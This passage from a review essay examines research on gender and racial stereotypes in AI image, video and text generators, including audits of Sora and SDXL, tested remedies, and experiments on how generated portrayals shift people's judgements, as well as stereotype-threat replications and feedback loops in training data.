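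*Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) found that Sora's nurses and secretaries were all women by default, but that it followed prompts such as "A male nurse" and "A muscular female person". Sora thus departed from its defaults more easily for one person's gender than for the races of two people.

When Nadeem and colleagues used the vaguer prompt "A CEO working. It could be male or female", all ten videos showed men. They rightly count this as a failure of debiasing. Each video on its own fits the prompt, which allows a male CEO, but if men and women were equally likely, all ten would show men only about once in 1,000 attempts.

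Standard tests of video generators can miss such skews. According to *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), they may check whether a doctor appears but not whether all the doctors are white men. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) examined videos from the newer systems Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1 for stereotypes about young people, blind people and truck drivers. It found stereotypes in the dialogue and sound as well as in the pictures, but it didn't cover race or gender.

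### Comparing videos as lists of numbers

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, developed a measure that doesn't require anyone to label the people in each video. They made 30 five-second videos for each subject, took 20 frames from each video and used CLIP to turn the frames into lists of numbers. The average of the 20 lists represents the video. To find out whether an occupation is closer to men or to women, they calculate for each of its videos

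association = average similarity to videos of men − average similarity to videos of women.

They use cosine similarity, as Lee and colleagues did for texts. The effect size, *d*, is the average association divided by its standard deviation. If videos of engineers are on average 0.02 more similar to the men's videos than to the women's, and the standard deviation is 0.04, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

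Sun and colleagues first compared videos of people with videos made from pleasant words, such as "love" and "freedom", and unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "murder". Videos of White people were closer to the pleasant videos than those of Black people were (*d* = 1.13), and videos of women were closer than those of men (*d* = 1.07). Some of these differences may come from CLIP's own learned associations. The researchers checked the measure against people's ratings of ten kinds of scene, such as lakes and garbage dumps, and found a correlation of 0.91, but none of the scenes was a portrait of a person, so the check can't rule out a bias in how CLIP represents faces.

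They then tested 17 occupations. The effect sizes for gender correlated at 0.93 with men's share of the real workforce, and those for race at 0.83 with white people's share. For seven academic awards (the six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science), the correlations were 0.88 with men's share of the winners and 0.99 with the share who weren't Black. The last figure is less impressive than it looks because it depends largely on the prizes for peace and literature. In each of the other five awards, at least 99% of winners weren't Black.

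The effect size can be small even when the videos show an unbalanced group. Human viewers labelled more than 27 of the 30 people as men in each of three sets (doctors, engineers and software developers), but the effects were at most medium. For doctors, *d* was −0.04, which looks balanced, probably because clothes and other details of the job affected the similarities. When Sun and colleagues compared the doctors with videos of male and female doctors instead of men and women in general, the effect rose above 0.8.

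### Asking for unbiased videos

Sun and colleagues then added a sentence to Sora's prompts for occupations and awards: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." This moved the videos closer to those of women and Black people, regardless of how close they had been before. Wang and colleagues had found that a nearly identical instruction made language models worse at recognising real differences between groups.

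For jobs associated with men or white people, this brought the effect sizes close to zero. For nurses and elementary school teachers, it strengthened an existing association with women. The Nobel Peace Prize's association with women also grew stronger, from −0.10 to −0.26.

Janitors and postal workers went from being closer to white people to being closer to Black people. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the five occupations it classes as Black-associated became more strongly associated with Black people. The abstract lists these two, the results section adds security guards, and the discussion includes all five.

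Before the change, the videos for these five occupations were on average slightly closer to white people (*d* = 0.27), and most real workers in each occupation are white. The instruction to avoid stereotypes therefore moved some of the videos away from the real majority and towards the stereotype. A user who wants an accurate or unstereotyped janitor would be better off without the instruction, but it also made Black people more visible among lawyers and scientists, so a user who wants more Black people on screen in general might still prefer it.

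The exact wording mattered as well. A version that said "response" instead of "output" did not significantly reduce the racial associations of the awards.

Raza and colleagues saw a similarly uneven result when they asked DALL-E 3 for diverse CEOs. The racial mix was fairly broad (40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white), but every CEO was a woman.

### Users who want to see people like themselves

Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, wanted pictures of stylish older Africans on a fashion runway. He told Michigan Public that Midjourney kept returning "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people", even when he asked for an elegant African man. He eventually succeeded by giving the program about 40 pictures to imitate, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, some of which he had retouched.

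His method worked, but it required private photographs and professional skill with images. Not every system allows it, either. When Sora launched, OpenAI let only some users upload pictures of people, because someone could misuse the feature to make fake videos of real individuals.

*I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, many of whom could also speak about race, language or gender. Participants said that generative AI sometimes affirmed their identities and sometimes misrepresented or erased them. Many distrusted the tools but kept using them because they needed the help. Johnson and colleagues call the extra money, checking and disclosure of personal data an "accessibility tax". Only part of the discussion concerned image generators, and the rest covered chatbots and image-description tools. The paper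 also cites earlier work in which image models reduced disabled people to a few stock types, which is consistent with Sora's depiction of wheelchair users as motionless.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

People disagree about whether developers can fix the problem. Teddy Ruge, a Ugandan entrepreneur, thinks Africans and others from poorer countries need to add enough pictures of themselves to the databases to become visible. In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) argue that correcting datasets and algorithms offers only short-term comfort and may hide the millions of real photographs from which the models learned these stereotypes. They want support for local photojournalism and, ultimately, a world in which health care doesn't depend on such pictures.

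Their argument is stronger for defaults than for failed requests. A model's output for "doctors help children in Africa" depends heavily on existing photographs. But a user who specifies a Black doctor and a white child doesn't want the image to follow those photographs, and a model that followed instructions better could draw the scene without any change to the historical record.

Dai and colleagues tested two ways to make Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotyped when the prompt is neutral. In the first, a language model rewrote the prompt. The second, called steering, changed the numbers that the text encoder produced from the prompt. It subtracted the numbers for "A man mover helping with relocation" from those for "A woman mover helping with relocation" and added twice the difference to the numbers for the neutral prompt.

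A remedy can lower a stereotype score simply by drawing something else, so the researchers gave each picture a combined score:

score = 100 × *Y* × (1 − *b*/5),

where *Y* is 1 if the picture still shows the requested scene and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is how stereotyped it looks, from 0 to 5. A picture of the right scene with a *b* of 2 scores 60, and any picture of the wrong scene scores 0. The table gives the average scores.

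| Method | Average stereotype | Pictures that show the scene | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting, stereotype not specified | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting, stereotype looked up in a database | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Rewriting, correct stereotype supplied | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering with the scene's own two prompts | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |
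| Steering with two longer prompts written by a model | 1.01 | 23.2% | 14.8 |

Rewriting prompts helped clearly only when the researchers told the language model which stereotype to avoid. A lookup identified the right stereotype for 40% of prompts. The last method removed the most stereotyping but usually failed to preserve the scene.

Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures, and it can misjudge them. It gave a stereotype score of 4 to a picture of a woman in an office with hunting trophies, while people had rated the same picture 0.42. When a different model rescored 297 of the scenes, the methods that used the correct stereotype still reduced stereotyping, but none significantly improved the combined score. The tests also used only neutral prompts, so they don't show whether either remedy would make Qwen-Image draw the female mover when a user explicitly asks for her.

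## Experiments on how AI portrayals change viewers' judgements

Researchers have tested whether skewed portrayals change what people believe by showing volunteers AI-generated pictures or descriptions and comparing their answers with those of people who saw something else. Most of these experiments consisted of a single online session.

### Choosing a financial manager

For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of such jobs in the United States. The researchers then tested whether the pictures changed people's idea of who does this job. In each of 100 rounds, participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black),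 and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Next they viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then repeated the 100 rounds. A control group viewed fractals instead.

Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated managers and 38.2% afterwards. In the control group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, which is conventionally close to a medium effect (*d* = 0.46). But with only about 50 of the 100 participants in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task.

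The comparison with fractals rules out practice or boredom as the cause, but showing that the skew in the pictures was responsible would require a third group that saw an evenly mixed set of financial managers. The results also can't show how many managers the participants thought were white men. Someone who believes that 40% are, and that every other group is smaller, could reasonably choose the white man in all 100 rounds.

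### Occupations in image search results

Online pictures of occupations were skewed before people could generate them with AI. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies of image search results. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) studied gender stereotypes in the results for occupations. In a 2022 experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio, people who had seen stereotyped results favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who had seen less stereotyped ones.

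Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues ran the largest of these search experiments, reported in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024). They preregistered it, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and 423 Americans completed it. One group looked up 22 occupations in Google Images and uploaded a picture for each, while another used Google News and uploaded text. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. All the participants rated the same occupations on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male) after their searches.

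The main measure was how far the ratings were from zero in either direction. On average, the picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of the text group or the control group, which hardly differed from each other. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated −0.32 on average and the picture group −0.62.

Participants rated each occupation just after choosing a picture of it. Someone who thinks of modelling as a female occupation might both upload a picture of a woman and rate the occupation as female, so the strong correlation between uploads and ratings (0.79) doesn't prove that the pictures caused the ratings. The comparison between groups is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to pictures or text.

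Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. People score higher if they sort faster when "men" shares a key with "science" than when "women" does. Psychologists interpret a higher score as a stronger automatic association between men and science. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group (*P* = 0.005) and 0.05 higher than the text group (*P* = 0.09). *P* is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

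The text group's average implicit bias score was about halfway between those of the picture and control groups and wasn't reliably different from either, so the results don't show that only pictures increase implicit bias. Three days later, the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group, which is some evidence that the effect can last beyond a session. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results only suggestive, partly because the scores were less stable across their two studies than the explicit ratings were.

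### Look-alike faces

To test the effect of a skew itself, researchers need to compare skewed pictures with balanced ones. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) made this comparison in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, after auditing the image model SDXL. For the audit, they generated 10,000 portraits for each of 32 professions and labelled them with their own face classifier. The table shows some of the results.

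| Profession | White | Black | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 62.3% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Professor | 51.9% | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Nurse | 64.3% | 23.6% | 99.3% |
| Firefighter | 40.5% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Musician | 28.3% | 52.4% | 1.2% |
| Janitor | 32.4% | 53.0% | 0.2% |
| Security guard | 7.0% | 87.5% | 0.1% |

White people were the largest group in 24 of the 32 professions. AlDahoul and colleagues emphasise that most of the people the model drew in low-status jobs, such as cleaner and security guard, were Black. Status can't be the whole explanation, because Black people were also the largest group among firefighters, soldiers and musicians.

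The prompt "a photo of a person" produced 65% men, while a sample of 88,714 faces from the LAION-5B training collection was half women. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the training data can't fully explain the model's biases. However, they selected that sample using caption words that included "woman" and "man", which the prompt doesn't contain. Seshadri and colleagues showed that such mismatches between captions and prompts can make a model seem to amplify a skew more than it does.

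The audit also measured racial homogenisation, or how alike the faces within each racial group looked. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in texts written by GPT-3.5. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each racial group, converted every face into a list of numbers, and calculated its average cosine similarity to the other faces in its group. White faces were the least alike, and Middle Eastern faces, with an average similarity of 0.61, were the most alike. In a small sample they inspected, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and all the women appeared to wear traditional clothes.

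When the researchers trained SDXL further on varied photographs of real people, the average similarity fell to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino faces. The same software measured both versions, so the drop shows that the original model drew people who looked too much alike. The ranking of the groups is less certain, because face-recognition software may distinguish people better in some groups than in others. Running it on real photographs of each group would show how much this affects the ranking.

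### Six pictures and an estimate

AlDahoul and colleagues then ran four preregistered studies with American participants. Each participant saw six pictures, either skewed ones from the original SDXL or varied ones from the modified versions, and afterwards estimated a percentage.

| Question | Skewed set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| What share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists are white? | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups |
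| What share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors are men? | Six men | Three men and three women |
| What share of Middle Eastern men have beards? | Six bearded men | Men with varying amounts of facial hair |
| What share of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? | Six women with covered heads | Three with covered heads and three without |

For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. People who saw the varied sets gave lower estimates than those who saw no pictures on all four questions. The skewed sets raised estimates for three questions but had no significant effect on the estimated share of white people.

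A lower estimate of the share of white journalists isn't necessarily more accurate, although the researchers describe it as less biased. Only one of the six journalists in the varied set was white, compared with about 59% of Americans. Anyone who relied on that set would badly underestimate the share of American journalists who are white. The study therefore shows that pictures can move estimates in either direction, but not that varied pictures make them more accurate.

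### An indirect test

Sim and colleagues used a less transparent design, telling participants that they were evaluating a prototype image generator and asking how many of its pictures looked like real photographs. Most participants saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, all made with SDXL. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women. Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test that measured how much more strongly they linked brilliance with men than with women. The three studies included 1,881 people, and sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

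The table shows the average scores. A higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance, and a dash means the study didn't include that group.

| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four match the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
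| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the scores. Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already strong and that 48 pictures were too few to strengthen it. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the scores in the first study (*d* = 0.29). In the second, the scores were significantly lower than those of people who had seen no pictures, but not lower than those of people who had seen only pictures of objects and animals. In the third, they did not lower the scores.

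When the comparison group in each study is the one that saw objects and animals, the three effects are 0.29, 0.13 and −0.08. They average about 0.11, which is small and could be due to chance. The researchers speculate that participants in the third study, in February 2025, may have been worn out by political news, but they did not test this.

The pictures didn't change what participants openly said about gender and brilliance either. In the first two studies, however, more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. The pictures they had seen while using the generators might have influenced their views, or people with such views might use image generators more.

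Few people want image generators to contradict stereotypes by default, even if such pictures reduce bias. When Sim and colleagues asked participants in the third study how image generators should depict occupations, 44% chose the real proportions of women and men, and 32% chose equal numbers. Only 4% chose to go against the stereotype, and about 1% chose to exaggerate real differences.

### Character descriptions from GPT-3.5

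Text can influence first impressions of a particular person as well as beliefs about a group. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 782 people, reported in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. Participants chose the traits that best fitted the faces in photographs of young white adults. Other people had already rated how strongly they associated each trait with men or women. The researchers measured each participant's gender stereotyping as the difference between the average ratings of the traits chosen for men's faces and for women's faces.

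Participants judged 24 faces without advice, then 24 more with what they thought was an AI's analysis of each face. The researchers had actually prepared the advice beforehand, independently of the faces. In the first two experiments, the program highlighted two of the six available traits. In the others, the advice was a description of about 30 words, which GPT-3.5 had written from three traits the researchers supplied.

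Advice that matched gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped in all four experiments. Advice that contradicted them led participants to give women the more masculine traits and men the more feminine ones. Neutral descriptions eliminated the gender difference in the third experiment. In the fourth, where GPT-3.5 no longer had to use the supplied traits word for word, participants chose the neutral traits less often and a small bias remained.

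Stereotyping fell when the advice contradicted stereotypes, which shows that the content of the advice drove the change. If doing the task twice, or receiving any advice from an AI, had made people rely more on stereotypes, the contradictory advice would have increased stereotyping too. The result also shows that developers can reduce users' stereotyping by changing what a model says about people.

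However, neither kind of advice made the judgements more accurate, because the advice was unrelated to the person in the photograph. A participant who accepted "ambitious" for every woman knew no more about the women than one who accepted "caring".

The researchers report that stereotyped advice was more persuasive. They divided the bias in participants' choices by the bias in the advice, so a score of 1 would mean complete agreement with the advice. In the second experiment, stereotyped advice scored 0.46 and advice that contradicted the stereotype scored 0.29. But this measure favours stereotyped advice because it includes any stereotyped bias participants had before they saw the advice. Suppose the advice has a gap of 2 points between men and women, participants start with a gap of 0.2 in the stereotyped direction, and each kind of advice moves them 0.7 points in its own direction. The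 scores are then (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 and (0.7 − 0.2)/2 = 0.25, although both kinds of advice had the same effect.

Participants accepted advice that contradicted the stereotype less often than advice that matched it, but only for men's faces. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning have weakened stereotypes of women more than stereotypes of men.

GPT-3.5's descriptions conveyed contradictory advice more effectively than highlighted traits did (0.45 in the third experiment, compared with 0.29 in the second), perhaps because a description reads like an explanation. In every experiment, the advice stayed on the screen while participants chose, so the results show that people follow such advice but not that they would judge the next stranger differently without it.

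### Generated faces and real job applicants

Generated portraits can also change the standard by which people judge real faces. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered hiring simulation with 570 American adults. All participants first rated the same four applicants for a customer service job. They then rated more applicants, whose profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces. Finally, everyone rated an identical set of applicants with photographs of real people.

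Participants who had seen the generated faces rated these last applicants as less hireable and less trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The likely cause is contrast, since earlier research found that ordinary people seem less attractive to someone who has looked at very attractive ones. The researchers had chosen generated faces that people rated as highly attractive, so a typical set might have a weaker effect.

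Such faces are common, however. An audit covered 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, 23 of which had enough rated pictures to compare. Human raters judged the faces from all 23 to be more attractive than photographs of real people, though no prompt had mentioned beauty. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 1.81 points for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, slightly less than the 2.06 points for the earlier GPT Image 1.5.

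The audit also found that software trained on people's ratings scored faces generated from prompts for white people above those for Black people in every generator. On one measure, the gap was 0.61 standard deviations among generated faces and 0.23 among photographs, so bias in the software can't account for all of it. The hiring result concerns attractive faces in general, so it doesn't show whether this racial gap changes how employers treat white and Black applicants.

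### Whether an AI label changes anything

In each of AlDahoul and colleagues' studies, half the conditions presented the pictures as AI-generated and the other half as an artist's work. The label did not significantly affect the estimates. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small one.

Labels mattered much more in another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, in which participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a second opinion and could change their answer. When an AI disagreed with them, they switched 32.7% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 16.8% if they thought it was a person. When the disagreeing opinion came from other people, they switched 31.8% of the time if they thought it came from an AI and 11.3% if they knew it came from people.

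The results are compatible because the label had a different purpose in each experiment. In the happy-or-sad task, participants could use it to judge how much to trust an adviser, and many probably assumed that a computer would be better at the task. The six pictures of accountants were not advice, and their content was the same whoever made them. A label also doesn't show that the set of pictures is skewed, which is what viewers most need to know.

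Warning people about stereotypes may help in some cases. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments in which 2,994 American adults chose among generated pictures. People were more likely to pick a stereotyped picture when more of the options were stereotyped. Chance explains part of this, since someone who picks at random from pictures of three male engineers and one female engineer will choose a man 75% of the time, but the study also found that people's existing biases contributed. Awareness of the stereotypes led participants to avoid those they considered harmful but not those they considered harmless.

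### Guessing the purpose of an experiment

Participants often work out what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. AlDahoul and colleagues' studies were especially open to this because participants had to record the perceived gender of each accountant in the six pictures and were then asked what percentage of accountants were men. Even someone with no wish to please might take the pictures as a hint. Glickman and Sharot's participants had a similar clue, because they chose financial managers, saw pictures they knew were of financial managers, and then chose again.

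Sim and colleagues disguised their purpose and used a test that is harder to fake, and they found no increase in bias from stereotyped pictures. This is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that demand effects inflated some of the other results. The results could also differ because Sim and colleagues measured a general association between men and brilliance, while the other studies asked about the occupations or groups in the pictures. A few pictures could easily change someone's estimate of how many accountants are men without affecting their ideas about intelligence. Demand effects are less likely to explain the results of the hiring simulation, because participants had no obvious reason to think that attractive faces should lower their ratings of later applicants.

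Together, the experiments provide good evidence that generated portrayals can briefly shift judgements about other people. The evidence is strongest when the question closely matches what people have just seen, and weaker for general associations. It is largely unknown how long the shifts last or how large they are outside an experiment. A participant who sees six pictures of men in a row has little other information to use, but someone at home sees generated pictures mixed with photographs, news and people they know. Those other sources could weaken the effect of any one set of pictures, while years of similar pictures could have a larger effect than a single session can show. To measure these effects, researchers would need to vary the pictures people see over months and test their judgements well after the last one.

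## Whether stereotyped portrayals limit people's choices or slow social change

Critics of stereotyped portrayals often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that portrayals limit what individuals attempt or achieve, as when a girl who sees only male engineers never considers engineering. The second is that they slow changes in how a society sees its groups, so that people still think of engineers as men long after many women have joined the profession. Either claim could be true without the other. Portrayals might discourage some girls from engineering even while public opinion is changing fast, or they might slow that change without affecting girls' plans.

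### From a portrayal to a choice

A portrayal can limit a person's own choices only if they see it, connect it with a group they belong to, and change their beliefs about themselves or about how others will treat them. The new belief then has to affect a decision, such as which course to take, or their performance in a test. Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence with AI output. Experiments with generated pictures and descriptions have mostly measured how people judge others. For example, AlDahoul and colleagues asked what share of accountants are men. The evidence on self-image, choices and test scores comes from television, classrooms, village politics and psychology laboratories.

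Stereotyped portrayals can also narrow people's options by influencing those who advise them. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), participants read a biography and wrote an essay recommending an occupation for its subject. Among those who worked with a deliberately biased language model, 71.4% recommended an occupation that matched the stereotype of the subject's gender, compared with 45% in the control group and 39% of those who worked with a neutral model. A careers adviser who used such a model could limit the options of a student who had never used it. The study did not test participants' choices about their own careers.

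Participants who used the neutral model also recommended an uneven mix of occupations, choosing stereotypically male ones for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. Treating women and men alike lowered the stereotype score, even though most recommendations for both were stereotypically male occupations.

### The looping effect

People also react to how others classify them. In the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect. Experts and officials tend to treat groups such as the poor, the obese or geniuses as definite classes with definite properties. Hacking calls the people in these groups "moving targets" because studying them changes them, so the old description no longer quite fits. In a British Academy lecture, he describes the effect as an interaction between a classification and the people classified (Hacking, 2007).

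People can conform to the way they are described or resist it. A boy whose school labels him a poor reader may stop reading, or he may set out to prove the school wrong. Gay people took over a category that doctors had used as a diagnosis, organised under it and changed what it meant. A Black woman who keeps reading about "resilient" Black women in generated text could try to live up to the description or come to resent it.

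The looping effect is more useful for explaining how portrayals could matter than for predicting what people will do, since both conformity and defiance would fit it. Hacking's examples also involve institutions that act on their classifications, as when a doctor's diagnosis determines a patient's treatment. A picture of a nurse has no such power over anyone, so its effect is probably weaker.

### Role models and fictional characters

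There is good evidence that seeing people like themselves in a role can change what people aim for. A 1993 law in India reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) surveyed adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Where a woman had led the council for two terms, the gap between adolescent girls' and boys' aspirations was 32% smaller than in villages where the post had never been reserved, and the gap in their schooling had disappeared. Young women's job opportunities had not changed, so the researchers mainly attribute these differences to the leaders' example.

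Much shorter contact can also affect girls' course choices. In *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?*, Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) sent women with scientific careers into French secondary schools for a single classroom visit. The visits made high-achieving girls in their final year more likely to enrol in selective, male-dominated science courses. The most effective visits improved pupils' view of scientific careers without dwelling on how few women have them.

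A real woman who runs a village council proves that a woman can get the job, which a fictional character can't do. But fiction can still influence major decisions. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea studied the spread of a Brazilian television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. Women in areas that received the network had fewer children.

The closest match to the fear that AI pictures limit people's choices is *Consuming images*, a set of experiments from 2002 on television commercials, cited in the review *Unpacking mathematical gender stereotypes*. Women who had watched stereotyped commercials avoided mathematics questions in favour of verbal ones and showed less interest in quantitative careers. These were laboratory experiments based on the theory of stereotype threat, which has done badly in larger tests since.

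### Stereotype threat and its replications

According to the theory of stereotype threat, people perform worse when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group, because they fear confirming it. Shieh and colleagues compared the names and gendered words in their generated stories with words that psychologists had used to bring stereotypes to mind, such as "Chang", "chopsticks" and "lipstick". They concluded that the stories could have the same effect on readers, but this depends on the psychological studies being sound.

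In one of the best-known studies, Johns, Schmader and Martens (2005) told some women that a mathematics test measured differences between the sexes. Those women scored 0.82 standard deviations lower than women who weren't told this. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen woman from the first group would score below one from the second about 72% of the time. But the estimate came from only 45 women, and its margin of error ran from 0.18 to 1.45.

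Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the study eight times with 1,502 people, 822 of them women. Women's scores dropped by 0.006 standard deviations under the threatening instructions, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.15 to a gain of 0.14. Even the largest drop in that range is smaller than the smallest drop in the original study's range. Women scored 0.37 standard deviations below men on average, but the threatening instructions did not widen the gap. The commentary *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* calls this the most rigorous test of the effect so far.

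Other large studies have also found no evidence that stereotype threat lowers girls' mathematics scores. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, tested 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14 and found no effect among the girls, even on harder tests or among girls who were more anxious about mathematics or identified more strongly with the subject or with their gender. Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, found no evidence that girls in a British mathematics competition did better when pupils were asked their gender after the test instead of before it. Earlier researchers had estimated that this change could help nearly 5,000 more American women a year earn credit in advanced calculus.

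In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy replies that stereotype threat is the worry itself, which is common and doesn't always lower scores. On this view, scores fall only when the worry is active, the test matters to the person and the questions are very hard. Murphy adds that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened, so the old experiments should no longer work as well. Murphy also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effects for race persist.

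A meta-analysis described in PsyPost's *Largest meta analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range from negligible to small* casts doubt on whether stereotype threat systematically lowers scores on important tests. But fewer than 10% of its studies offered participants an incentive to do well, so the question remains open. A commenter on Murphy's essay objects that the founding 1995 paper defined the threat as a risk of confirming the stereotype, and that dropping poor performance from the definition keeps the term without defending the original claim.

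The evidence on race is more limited. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect of stereotype threat on students at a historically Black university, whether a Black woman or a white man ran the session. Being surrounded by Black peers could protect these students, so the result may not apply elsewhere. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, planned in *PSA005* to test about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites, using three ways of increasing the threat and three of reducing it. Murphy says that what may be the largest test of this kind is still in progress.

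A story about a struggling Maria is therefore unlikely to noticeably lower the next test score of a girl who reads it, at least through this mechanism. Murphy argues that such worries also influence whether women enter and stay in scientific fields, which the studies of test scores don't address. The role-model research suggests that portrayals could affect choices more than performance, though no one has shown this for generated portrayals.

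### Models that learn from old text

Stereotyped portrayals could slow social change even if they didn't lead anyone to lower their ambitions. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) make the best-known version of this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where they call the danger "value-lock". Social movements change the language people use and the stories they tell about groups. A language model learns from text written before it was trained, so it can keep producing older, less inclusive descriptions after many people have abandoned them.

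As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they also wrote or updated articles about earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned from less complete coverage. Movements that get little press coverage may hardly enter the training text at all, and news outlets that ignore peaceful protests but report violent ones distort the record of other movements.

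A made-up example shows how old text can outweigh new. Suppose a new way of describing a group appears in 60% of this year's texts and 10% of earlier ones, and this year's texts make up a tenth of the training data. The new description then appears in 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% of the training texts. A model that matched its data perfectly would use it a quarter as often as current writers do. If post-training squared the probabilities, as in the earlier example of engineers, the share would fall to about 3%.

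The argument also assumes that developers can't afford to retrain large models often enough to keep up with social change. That assumption now looks weak, because developers update their models often. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed an existing set of chatbot conversations that spans about a year and includes three successive versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Not every new version is completely retrained, but Bender and colleagues allowed that smaller updates might work if developers chose the data carefully.

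Frequent updates don't guarantee better portrayals. The share of men rose from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL, for example. But models don't simply repeat the patterns of older text, since the language models discussed here made at least 77% of the American CEOs in their output women. Value-lock describes a model that has only been trained on text better than a finished product that its developer has adjusted.

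### Generated pictures in the training data

Models could also make their own stereotypes self-sustaining. People post generated pictures online, developers collect them to train the next model, and that model's pictures go online in turn. If each model exaggerates the skew in its data, the skew could grow even if society stays the same.

Whether it would keep growing depends on two numbers. Let *k* be the factor by which a model multiplies the skew in its training data, measured as the distance from an even split, and let α be the share of generated pictures in that data. Then

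next skew = *k* × [(1 − α) × real skew + α × previous model's skew].

If each model multiplies the gender skew in its training data by a factor *k*, the skew never grows when *k* is 1, regardless of the share of generated pictures. If *k* is 1.2 and the real pictures are 20 percentage points from an even gender split, the first model, trained only on real pictures, is 24 points off. If generated pictures then make up 20% of the data, later models level off at about 25 points. If they make up 80%, the skew rises with each generation until every picture shows the same gender. Runaway amplification thus requires both a model that amplifies the skew and a very large share of generated data.

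Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested one round of this loop. They took almost 2.8 million captioned web pictures, replaced varying shares of them, from none to all, with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the same captions, and trained a version of CLIP on each mixture. One of their tests measured how well each version found the right picture for a caption across different groups of people. As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap between women and men narrowed, the gap between age groups widened, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of their results showed no consistent trend.

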